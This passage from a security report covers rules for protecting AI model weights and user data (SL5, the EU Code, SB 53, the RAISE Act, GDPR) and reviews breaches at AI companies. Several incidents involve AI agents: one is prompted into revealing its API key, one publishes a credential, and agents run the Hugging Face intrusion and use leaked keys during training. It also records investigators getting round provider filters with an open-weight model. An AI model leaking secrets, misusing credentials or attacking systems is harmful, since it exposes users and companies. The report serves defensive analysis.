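RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, because existing products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to design the missing protections. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls for a national effort to speed up the work.

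The task force published its first draft in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. They propose a network with no outside connection. The machines that use the weights would sit inside this network in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, and would run only code that the company has tested and signed.

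A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief even if every other defence failed. The company's own engineers would be subject to the same limit and would have to carry larger files between sites on encrypted disks. The limit could also make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, according to the draft.

Some of the necessary technology does not exist yet. The draft calls for chips that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the server, but Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips rely on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory. Commercial chip protections also generally do not cover physical attacks like TEE.fail. Staff vetting is another problem, because a private employer cannot investigate applicants as thoroughly as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether companies can solve this without government help.

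The design best suits a company that uses its most capable models for its own research, since customers cannot reach a model on an isolated network. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, like NIST's planned guidance for AI developers. It is incomplete, concentrating on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and leaving most other controls to later versions. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this does not commit either company to adopting it.

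### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The Act does not define "adequate", so independent experts wrote a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as adequate for this purpose.

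Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, demonstrate their compliance in some other way. Even for companies that sign, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

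Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the goal to include insiders, non-state outside attackers and any other attackers the company expects. The first two groups roughly match RAND's SL3. A company that does not expect attacks by states could therefore choose a goal well below SL5, although it must consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

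The Code then lists measures for reaching the goal. A company must keep a register of every place where it stores unreleased weights, encrypt them in storage, and review at least every six months which people and programs can use them. It must also check the backgrounds of employees who could gain access, and test its defences with simulated attacks. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It needs outside security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and it is usually the first to judge whether that is the case.

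These commitments do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. It also means that a developer's obligations for a model can end when a competitor publishes the weights of a better one.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to send the AI Office a security report before putting a model on the market. The report must explain how their measures meet the security goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The public may see only a summary. Signatories also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a theft of weights. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

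### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. They must follow the plan, review it every year, and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law does not specify any security measures.

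A company can comply fully by following a weak plan, but it risks a fine if it falls short of an ambitious one. A promise to "encrypt every copy of the weights" is easier to break than a promise to "use appropriate safeguards", so the law may encourage vague plans. Companies can leave out details that would help attackers, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

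California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or bodily injury (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report is due within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law does not require reports of stolen API keys or leaked prompts as such. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but the clause that sets fines mentions only large developers.

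New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act closer to SB 53. As under SB 53, large developers have to publish a safety plan, which covers the security of unreleased weights, but they have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

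New York may later go further than California, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write additional rules, as Pozza, Scott and White describe in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York does not currently require independent audits, while Illinois will require them starting in 2028. New York lawmakers removed an audit requirement from an earlier version of the act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

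### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the prompts and account details that these AI laws largely leave out. It requires any organisation that handles personal data to protect it in a way appropriate to the risk. This standard is loosely worded, but companies must meet it, and one with poor security breaks the law even if it publishes an honest description of that security.

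After a leak of personal data, the organisation responsible for the data has 72 hours to notify its regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to harm anyone. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It does not have to tell them if the data was encrypted and whoever took it does not have the key, which gives companies another reason to store keys separately from the data.

Suppose the clinic in the earlier example is in France, and a thief steals the doctors' notes from its AI provider. The clinic has to notify the French regulator, because it decided to collect the notes and use the tool. The provider has to tell the software firm without undue delay, and the firm has to tell the clinic, which then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. The deadline does not limit how long a company can take to notice an intrusion, so if the provider takes 30 days to detect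 the theft, the regulator may hear about it more than a month after it happened.

Italy's data protection authority applied these rules to OpenAI after a fault in March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. The authority temporarily blocked the company from processing Italians' data, and the service returned in April after OpenAI made changes. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the leak, had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not told people enough about this, and had no proper age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The case therefore gives little guidance on how AI companies should report leaks, especially because most of the findings concerned general privacy rather than security.

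The rules differ in who decides how much security is enough:

| Rules | Required security | First report to the authorities | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | "Adequate"; signatories set a goal and take the listed measures or equivalents | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Whatever the company's published plan promises | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
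| RAISE Act | The company's published plan, plus any rules the new office adds | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| GDPR | Appropriate to the risk | 72 hours | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for failures of security or notification, whichever is higher |

A company's duties depend heavily on what a thief takes. If someone copies a developer's newest weights and nobody is hurt, the developer must report the theft within five days if it has signed the EU Code, but SB 53 does not require a report. The GDPR usually would not apply, because the thief has not taken users' records. If someone steals a million Europeans' chats, the GDPR applies, but the EU Code and SB 53 may not.

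### Court orders that override deletion

The law can also force a company to keep data it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted its chat logs as evidence of whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days.

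The order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. For those API customers, OpenAI had no stored logs to preserve.

OpenAI objected, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. In October, Wang issued a further order that ended the general duty to save new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs already saved under the first order and continue saving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

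An order like this increases the amount of data an intruder could steal. The service in the earlier example, which receives a million prompts a day and keeps them for 30 days, would have gone from storing 30 million prompts to storing 166 million in the 136 days before the duty ended. OpenAI kept the preserved data in a separate store with restricted access, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

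In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to remove details that identified users from a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and give the sample to the publishers' side. Stein upheld this order in January 2026. The sample came from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, so it consisted of older chats that OpenAI still had, not the deleted ones it had been saving since May. Court rules restrict who can read the sample and what they can do with it. But removing names and email addresses does not always hide a person's identity, because people often describe their job, town or illness in the conversation itself.

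## Incident reports: exposed logs and stored prompts

AI companies have exposed users' conversations, often without an attacker breaking in. Public accounts of five incidents between 2023 and 2026 are detailed enough to show what went wrong and which ordinary precaution would have prevented each one. DeepSeek and 302.ai left stored data open to anyone on the internet, and Together AI lost copies it had made for testing. OpenAI twice let strangers see ChatGPT users' data, once through a software fault and once through a badly designed feature.

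### A database without a password

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, became famous in January 2025 when it released its R1 model. Wiz, a company that sells cloud security software, checked what DeepSeek's systems exposed to the internet. Its researchers found about 30 subdomains, which are separate addresses under a company's main one. Most led to harmless pages such as the chatbot and the instructions for programmers.

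A server has numbered entry points called ports, and ordinary web pages use only two of them. The researchers also tried others and, within minutes, found ports on two subdomains that led to a ClickHouse database, which companies often use to store and search logs. The database required no username or password, so anyone could run commands on it from a browser. The researchers listed its tables and found one with more than a million log entries, including chats and API keys in readable text.

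The oldest entries dated from 6 January 2025, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January. These dates do not show how long the database was open. DeepSeek could have connected it to the internet after 6 January, or the database could have been open for months, with older entries deleted automatically. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch, in less than an hour according to Wiz's chief technology officer, who told Reuters that other people had probably found it too because it was so easy to find.

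If somebody else found the exposed database, DeepSeek may not be able to tell. Wiz reported that visitors had full control of the database, and ClickHouse normally stores its record of past commands in the database itself. An intruder could therefore have copied the chats and then deleted the evidence, which is why NIST and OWASP recommend storing such records on a separate system. Wiz also warned that an intruder might have been able to read other files on the server, depending on its settings, but did not test this.

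Fortune (2025) and TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history* covered the discovery but relied on Wiz's post, so they do not independently confirm it. Wiz also had a commercial reason to publicise a customer-data exposure at a famous company. Its account is still credible because it gives the exact ports and commands, and because DeepSeek closed the database after hearing from Wiz.

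Either a password or a firewall that accepted connections only from DeepSeek's own machines would have kept outsiders out of the database. ClickHouse comes with a default account that has no password, and NIST's control IA-5 requires organisations to replace such defaults. Keeping API keys out of the logs would have stopped a reader of the logs from using those keys to get into other systems, though it would not have protected the chats.

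### Public storage

302.ai is an aggregator that offers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of its files in Microsoft cloud storage that anyone could open. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), the files took up 22.72 terabytes, nearly all of it images, video and audio.

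The bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs. Each recorded the user's prompts, the answers, the model, the time and the cost. Some contained home addresses and dates of birth, which users had probably typed in themselves. About 26,000 compressed files held conversation summaries and the documents users had attached. Some businesses had built their own products on 302.ai, so the bucket held their customers' messages too. The researchers found support chats from a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai.

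The 144,000 chat logs made up less than 1% of the files in the bucket. If they averaged 50 kilobytes each, they would total about 7 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in just over a minute at 100 megabytes a second. Copying the whole bucket at that speed would take more than two and a half days. A limit on outgoing traffic would therefore protect the chats much less than the videos.

Cybernews could not establish why the bucket was public, although its researchers thought it was probably an accident. One possible explanation is that making the whole bucket public is the simplest way to let users' browsers load the images they generate. A safer method is to keep the bucket private and create a link for each image that expires after a few minutes. 302.ai could also have stored chats separately from images, so that a mistake with one did not expose the other.

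302.ai took the data offline after the researchers contacted it. Tech Times UK does not report how long the data was exposed, but it does report that the researchers found no evidence of criminals downloading the files. This is only mildly reassuring, because Microsoft's storage service logs file reads only if the customer turns that feature on, and an outside researcher could not normally see the log anyway.

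### Copies made for testing

Together AI's *Security event*, a notice to customers, concerns some of the prompts sent to its serverless service in June and July 2026. The company had restricted access to its customers' prompts, but then published a key that gave access to them. Serverless customers pay for each request and share the company's machines instead of renting their own.

The company announced the leak on 21 November. Faisal reports that the samples in its Hugging Face repository came from requests to three models, mostly on 24 June and on 4, 8 and 14 July, and that staff had permission to collect them. The coding agent that published the credential was working on a different project, xorl, whose code is public.

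Together AI's automatic scanner spotted the credential and the company reversed the change, but an outsider had already copied the credential and used it to download the samples. Five of the secrets the outsider then tested were decoys from an experiment described in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). At the time of the announcement, Together AI was still checking whether the samples contained any real secrets.

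A scanner on the agent's machine could have blocked the credential before it leaked. Least privilege would have helped too, since an agent writing public code had no obvious need for a credential that gave access to customers' prompts. A short-lived token might have expired before the outsider could use it.

Deleting the samples promptly might also have prevented the loss. With a 30-day limit, Together AI would have deleted the last of the four main batches by 13 August, and anyone who used the credential after that would have found none of them. Faisal does not say when the download happened or how long the credential was public, so it is unclear whether this would have been soon enough.

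Together AI has since adopted narrower or short-lived credentials, made zero data retention the default for new accounts, and changed its rules for coding agents. It also checks every pull request (a proposed code change) for credentials. This check may come too late for a public project, because outsiders can usually see a pull request as soon as somebody opens it. The narrower credentials are more useful, since they limit the damage even if the check misses one.

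The company understands that the samples have been deleted and has no reason to believe that the outsider shared them. Nobody can prove that a thief has deleted every copy, so affected customers still need to replace any secrets they put in their prompts.

Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that agents posted internal images, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations. An agent that can publish to a public site may post internal files as an ordinary part of its task. A company can reduce this risk by having a person approve anything the agent publishes, although the review uses up some of the time the agent saves.

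### Mix-ups between customers

A company can also leak data to its own customers, as happened with the ChatGPT fault that the Italian authority investigated. Users noticed other people's chat titles on 20 March 2023, and OpenAI took the service offline. Later that week it published an unusually detailed explanation. The fault was in redis-py, a free software library that many other companies also use.

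ChatGPT kept information about users in a cache so that it did not have to consult its main database every time. Its servers reached the cache through a shared set of connections. A server would send a request on one connection, collect the answer, and then make the connection available for another request. The fault appeared when the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer:

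1. The server asked the cache for Alice's details, then cancelled the request.
2. The cache sent the answer anyway, and it stayed in the connection.
3. The server used the same connection to ask for Bob's details.
4. It collected the first answer waiting there, which was Alice's, and treated it as Bob's.

Usually the leftover answer was of the wrong type, so Bob saw an error message, but if he had asked for the same type of information as Alice, ChatGPT showed him hers. The fault rarely mattered until 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, when OpenAI made a change to its server that caused many more cancellations.

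Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. These included names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of credit cards, but no full card numbers. Some confirmation emails went to the wrong people, and some subscribers who opened their account page could have seen another person's details. A stranger may also have been able to see the first message of a new conversation.

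OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached anyone else, because someone had to open one of those emails or pages at the right time to see them. It could not rule out earlier cases. As part of its response, it improved its logging so that it could tell when the fault was happening.

OpenAI also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, which would have prevented the mix-up. Encrypting each user's cached data with a separate key would have had a similar effect, since the server would have tried to open one user's data with another user's key and failed. Passwords and firewalls could not have helped, because both users had logged in properly and the request came from OpenAI's own server.

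### Misleading choices and defaults

In the other ChatGPT incident, users exposed their own conversations through a sharing feature that worked as designed. ChatGPT lets users share a conversation by sending a link. In 2025 OpenAI added a checkbox that made the conversation "discoverable", with smaller text explaining that it could then appear in web searches. At the end of July, *Fast Company* reported that a simple Google search brought up nearly 4,500 of these conversations. Some described mental health problems or other private matters, and a few included enough detail to identify the person.

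OpenAI removed the checkbox within about a day and asked search engines to remove the pages. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment and said it had made accidental sharing too easy. Removing the pages from Google did not remove other people's copies. The news site *404 Media* reported a few days later that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the conversations.

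The checkbox was empty by default, so OpenAI could fairly say that users had agreed. But someone sending a recipe or a letter to a friend may tick a box without thinking about search engines, and agreement is weak evidence of what users wanted if the screen makes that mistake easy. OpenAI could have shown users a preview of the public page, asked for a second confirmation, or added a short instruction to the code of each shared page telling search engines to ignore it.

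xAI's chatbot Grok gave its users even less warning. *Forbes* reported in August 2025 that Google had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Pressing Grok's share button created a public page that search engines could find, and users did not have to tick anything. In that case the default itself was the problem.

Security audits may miss mistakes like these because the system is working as designed. An auditor checking whether OpenAI encrypts its stored chats would find nothing wrong with a page that OpenAI deliberately made public. Asking ordinary people to try the feature and then say who they think can read the chat would be more likely to reveal the problem.

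### Limits of incident reports as evidence

The five main incidents need different remedies, and the time for which data was exposed is often unknown.

| Incident | Failure | Length of exposure | Who noticed | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 | No authentication | Unknown | Wiz | A password or firewall |
| 302.ai, 2026 | Public storage | Unknown | Cybernews | A private bucket with temporary links |
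| Together AI, 2026 | Copies made for testing | Unknown | The company's scanner noticed the credential | Scanning before publication; a narrower credential |
| ChatGPT cache, 2023 | Mix-up between customers | About nine hours, possibly with earlier cases | Users | A check that the data matches the user |
| ChatGPT sharing, 2025 | Misleading choice | Unknown | Journalists | Keeping shared chats out of search engines |

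Outsiders noticed four of the five problems first. That proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often AI companies miss their own leaks, because the public is much more likely to hear about a leak when an outsider finds it. A company that finds an open database itself can close it quietly, unless the law or a contract requires it to tell somebody. Even then, a report to a regulator may never become public.

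Incident reports are good evidence of how leaks happen. One well-documented case is enough to show that a coding agent can publish a credential, or that a cancelled request can send data to the wrong user. Another company can check its own systems for the same weakness without knowing how common it is. But the reports do not give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many incidents happened in total and how many companies or databases could have had one.

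Comparing companies by their published incidents is particularly misleading:

Published incidents = incidents × share detected × share of those made public

Suppose one company has 10 incidents in a year, detects eight and publishes all eight. Another has 20, detects 10 and publishes one. The first company had half as many incidents, but it looks worse to the public because it has better monitoring and is more honest.

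Some companies do not know they have anything to report. The security company Dragos, where Moore works, found signs of breaches at three inference providers, which it did not name. None of them knew until the researchers told them, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. The aggregator OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers after investigating the findings. As of 1 December, it had not named those providers either. OpenRouter told the customers it thought might be affected, but people who used the same providers through another service could not tell from the announcement whether they should worry.

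Companies that publish incident reports can still leave out important numbers. The inference provider Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, said that one of its October 2026 breaches affected a "limited number" of accounts (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). That could mean five accounts or 500. A count would help outsiders judge how serious the breach was, and it is hard to see how it would help another attacker.

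NEAR AI sells a service that uses confidential computing to keep prompts private. On 9 November, the company reported in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the free software that runs models on its servers. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents. Those agents were on an older system without confidential computing. Logs had also exposed two customers' API keys, which NEAR AI cancelled.

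NEAR AI also admitted that, on 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, even those in the service's confidential mode. The admission is embarrassing for a company that sells privacy, which makes it more convincing than a reassurance to customers. But the company published it the day after the exposure, while still investigating, so the figures could change.

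NEAR AI said it had found no indication that the intruder opened stored conversations in its Private Chat product. Such a finding is good evidence that nobody read the conversations if the system logs every time somebody opens a file and the intruder could not alter the log. Without such a log, investigators would find no sign of access however much the intruder copied. A company can make its report more useful by saying which records its investigators examined and what period those records covered.

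## Incident reports: stolen keys and breaches through suppliers

Some AI organisations have lost keys through their own mistakes. Others have suffered supplier breaches, in which an intruder reaches a company's data or secrets through a vendor or software the company relies on.

### A published key at xAI

In early 2025 an xAI employee left an API key in a public code repository on GitHub. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 models that were private or fine-tuned (trained further on more specialised material). One was an unreleased version of the chatbot Grok. Others had names such as "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04", which suggest that xAI built them for Elon Musk's other businesses.

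GitGuardian's scanners sent the employee an automatic alert on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to report the leak through xAI's bug bounty programme, and the repository disappeared a few hours later.

The alert in March went only to the person who had made the mistake. xAI did not need to depend on that person, because it had issued the key itself. A company that issues keys can arrange for GitHub to notify it when one appears in public code, and can then revoke the key automatically.

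The key let its holder send prompts to the models but not copy their weights. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who publicised the leak, saw no sign that it exposed users' or government data, but he warned that models trained on a company's private data might reveal details of its internal work. Anyone with the key could also have collected many answers and used them to train a competing model, a practice known as distillation.

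Nobody has shown that a stranger used the key, and outsiders cannot determine whether one did without xAI's request logs. xAI did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's questions.

### A stolen key at METR

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, often before their release. In March 2026 an attacker stole one of its API keys and used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks. METR (2026) later published a detailed account of how this happened.

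A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server and had used AI to code a web page for controlling them. The page was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault disabled the login without warning and left the page open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching public lists of new websites for names related to AI. The attacker then prompted an agent to reveal its API key, and also set up a way to get back into the server later.

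The theft did not show up on a bill, because the developer of the models had given METR the credits for free. METR also could not set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were used to evaluations that consumed enormous amounts of text and produced strange error messages, so the extra traffic did not look unusual. METR's internal usage page did not show everyone when the provider was rate-limiting requests.

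METR limited the damage by keeping its keys separate. The stolen key worked only with public models. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their normal safeguards, but the researcher had no access to those. If METR had used one key for everything, a fault in one person's web page could have exposed several developers' unreleased models.

In May, after a tip that hackers were targeting it, METR saw attackers using AI agents to probe its public systems. During the same period, it had accidentally published a tool with a bug that made it possible to search unpublished test results, including some from sensitive models. The attackers tried the tool's address in passing, but METR found no sign that they had noticed the bug. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR paid a reward.

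METR's security consultant, Calif, checked the findings on the stolen key, which makes them more reliable than those of a purely internal review. METR showed the account to several AI companies before publishing it and made what it describes as minor changes to the wording. It has since added spending alerts where it can, shortened the life of its credentials and hired a head of security.

### An intrusion through a dataset at Hugging Face

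Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that users upload to its site. In July 2026, an attacker uploaded a dataset that exploited two weaknesses in this system to run code on a processing machine. The attacker then took control of the underlying server, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and computing clusters, and used them to enter several clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data.

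AI agents carried out the whole intrusion, and Hugging Face's records of it contain more than 17,000 events. OpenAI later said its models were responsible. In September 2026 OpenAI also reported that models had used leaked keys during training.

Hugging Face noticed the attack when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security warnings, connected several of them. The company closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials the attacker had reached. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

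The investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the attack records from reaching another company. Investigators who send such records to an outside model should revoke the credentials first.

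A machine that opens files from strangers is more exposed to attack than most, so its owner should assume that somebody will eventually take it over. The most useful precaution at Hugging Face would have been to keep credentials for other systems off any such machine and the server it runs on.

### From a poisoned package to Mercor

LiteLLM is free gateway software that lets a program use many providers' models in the same way. A company that runs it typically gives it a key for each provider. KPMG puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month. In March 2026 a criminal group turned it into a tool for stealing secrets:

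1. The group tampered with Trivy, a free security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically while preparing new versions.
2. The tampered scanner gave the group access to the token that the developers used to publish on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages.
3. On 24 March the group used the token to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM.
4. On computers that installed them, hidden code collected secrets and sent them to a server the group controlled.
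5. PyPI removed both versions within hours.

KPMG emphasises the model keys that passed through the gateway, but the code also looked for cloud credentials and passwords elsewhere on the computer. One version ran whenever Python started, so it could steal secrets even from people who had installed LiteLLM only because another package needed it.

KPMG's figure works out to about 130,000 LiteLLM downloads an hour. The number of victims is probably far lower, because many downloads are automatic and request a fixed, older version. Specifying a fixed version is also the simplest protection. A company that waits a few days before installing new releases gives other people time to find the poisoned ones.

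One victim was Mercor, which hires specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. An extortion group claimed to have a large amount of Mercor's data, though it had a reason to exaggerate how much. *Wired* reported that Meta had paused its work with the company.

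The tasks a developer orders from Mercor, and the instructions for grading them, can reveal what the developer is trying to teach its next model. A developer could therefore lose research secrets because a vendor had installed LiteLLM, a package whose maintainers had used a tampered scanner. The developer would not have found the danger by checking its own computers for LiteLLM.

### Services that store many companies' keys

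Braintrust sells software for monitoring and testing AI products. Its customers store their keys for model providers with it so that it can send test requests on their behalf. After an intruder got into one of its accounts in May 2026, Braintrust asked every customer to rotate those keys, according to TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*. It had discussed the incident with one affected customer and had found no evidence of wider exposure. A spokesperson said there was "no evidence of a breach", which is hard to reconcile with a compromised account and an affected customer unless Braintrust was using "breach" very narrowly.

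It still made sense to ask all customers to replace their keys, because they had to treat them as stolen until Braintrust could establish which ones the intruder had copied. If a service has 1,000 customers with three keys each, an intruder who gets into just one system may put 3,000 keys at risk. At an hour per key, the customers would spend 3,000 hours replacing them, even if the intruder had copied only one.

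A customer also takes on more risk with each service it signs up to. Suppose a company gives keys to five services, each with a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. The breaches in October 2026 did not look independent. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents that month, and three more in the first days of November.

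One of the nine was OpenCode, a coding agent with an online console. It blamed a "legacy system" and said the attackers were attempting distillation. Some users reported bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars from stolen access. The keys could belong to individual programmers, who are less likely than a company to have someone watching their spending. Comet, which sells a monitoring and testing tool called Opik, also had an incident in October. Opik poses a risk similar to Braintrust's because both can hold keys for sending test requests.

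The attackers at these platforms looked particularly for stored keys to AI models. Criminals resell access to the models through their own gateways while the keys' owners pay, a practice security researchers call LLMjacking. Greig reports that investigators at Google saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off access.

Read and McCarthy, who work for Wiz, tracked the use of two business customers' keys after a breach at an unnamed vendor. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested each key with a single request. For the next few days, a program sent between 14 and 120 requests a day to check that the keys still worked. On the fourth day, the thief began testing one of the keys with models from many developers. A few hours later, the thief started using it heavily, making about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, roughly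 nine in ten of them successful, before the owner shut off the key.

A spending alert would probably have missed the small daily checks and gone off only once the heavy use began. The owners could have done better by restricting where the keys worked. Requests with either key had come mainly from the vendor's servers, while the thief's first test came from a home internet connection. If the keys had worked only from the vendor's network addresses, that test would have failed.

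Such a restriction does not help if an intruder sends requests from the vendor's own machines. A customer can limit the damage by giving each vendor a separate key with its own spending limit. If strange charges appear on one key, the customer knows which vendor to call.

### Fireworks AI and three of its customers

Fireworks AI runs models and lets customers upload data to train and test them. On 6 October 2026 it found an intruder using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the intruder had read environment variables from customers' testing jobs. Environment variables are settings that a program receives from the computer it runs on, and programmers often use them to supply API keys.

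Fireworks initially said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' datasets or models. A month later, after an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks said the intruder had reached account and billing information and, in a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. The early notice was useful as a warning, but customers who relied on it to assess the breach would have underestimated the damage.

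In another intrusion, on 23 October, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines. The next day they reached those machines and ran their own program on them. Fireworks detected this the same day, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the attackers reached tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Claims Journal carried the Bloomberg story as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Like many of its customers, Fireworks had trusted a supplier that attackers then broke into.

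Uber, Notion and the coding company Cursor all traced losses to Fireworks. As David points out, none of their statements confirms that a single intrusion caused all of these losses.

**Uber.** Uber had set up cloud storage for Fireworks to use. On 7 October an attacker used Fireworks's credentials to read driver's licence records there. Uber's alerts did not go off. The credentials were valid, so the access may have looked normal. Fireworks had discovered the misuse on 6 October but did not notify Uber until 9 October. Uber then cut the connection. If Fireworks had notified Uber on 6 October, Uber might have prevented the theft.

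*Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the attacker's access to Uber's data was discovered on 13 October. Uber reported the theft to state attorneys general on 10 November. It affected more than 149,000 people, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026). A "limited number" of affected accounts, as Fireworks put it, can therefore mean many people.

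**Cursor.** Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how the attacker used each set of stolen credentials to find more:

1. Fireworks exposed a key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions from storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks.
2. A few of the records contained credentials that Cursor had not removed.
3. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor used. These held old source code, support emails and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
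4. On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that supplied extensions to Cursor's users.
5. Up to 5,000 users may have received a malicious copy in the 11 hours or so before Cursor removed them.

Cursor cancelled Fireworks's key after it noticed the intrusion, but by then the attacker had other credentials and no longer needed it. Cursor says the session records exposed the API credentials of fewer than 0.01% of its customers, though an attacker may need only one working credential to continue. Cursor could have interrupted the chain early by scanning the records for secrets before sharing them. It has since extended secret scanning to all its code and some other internal data, and has restricted where more of its credentials work.

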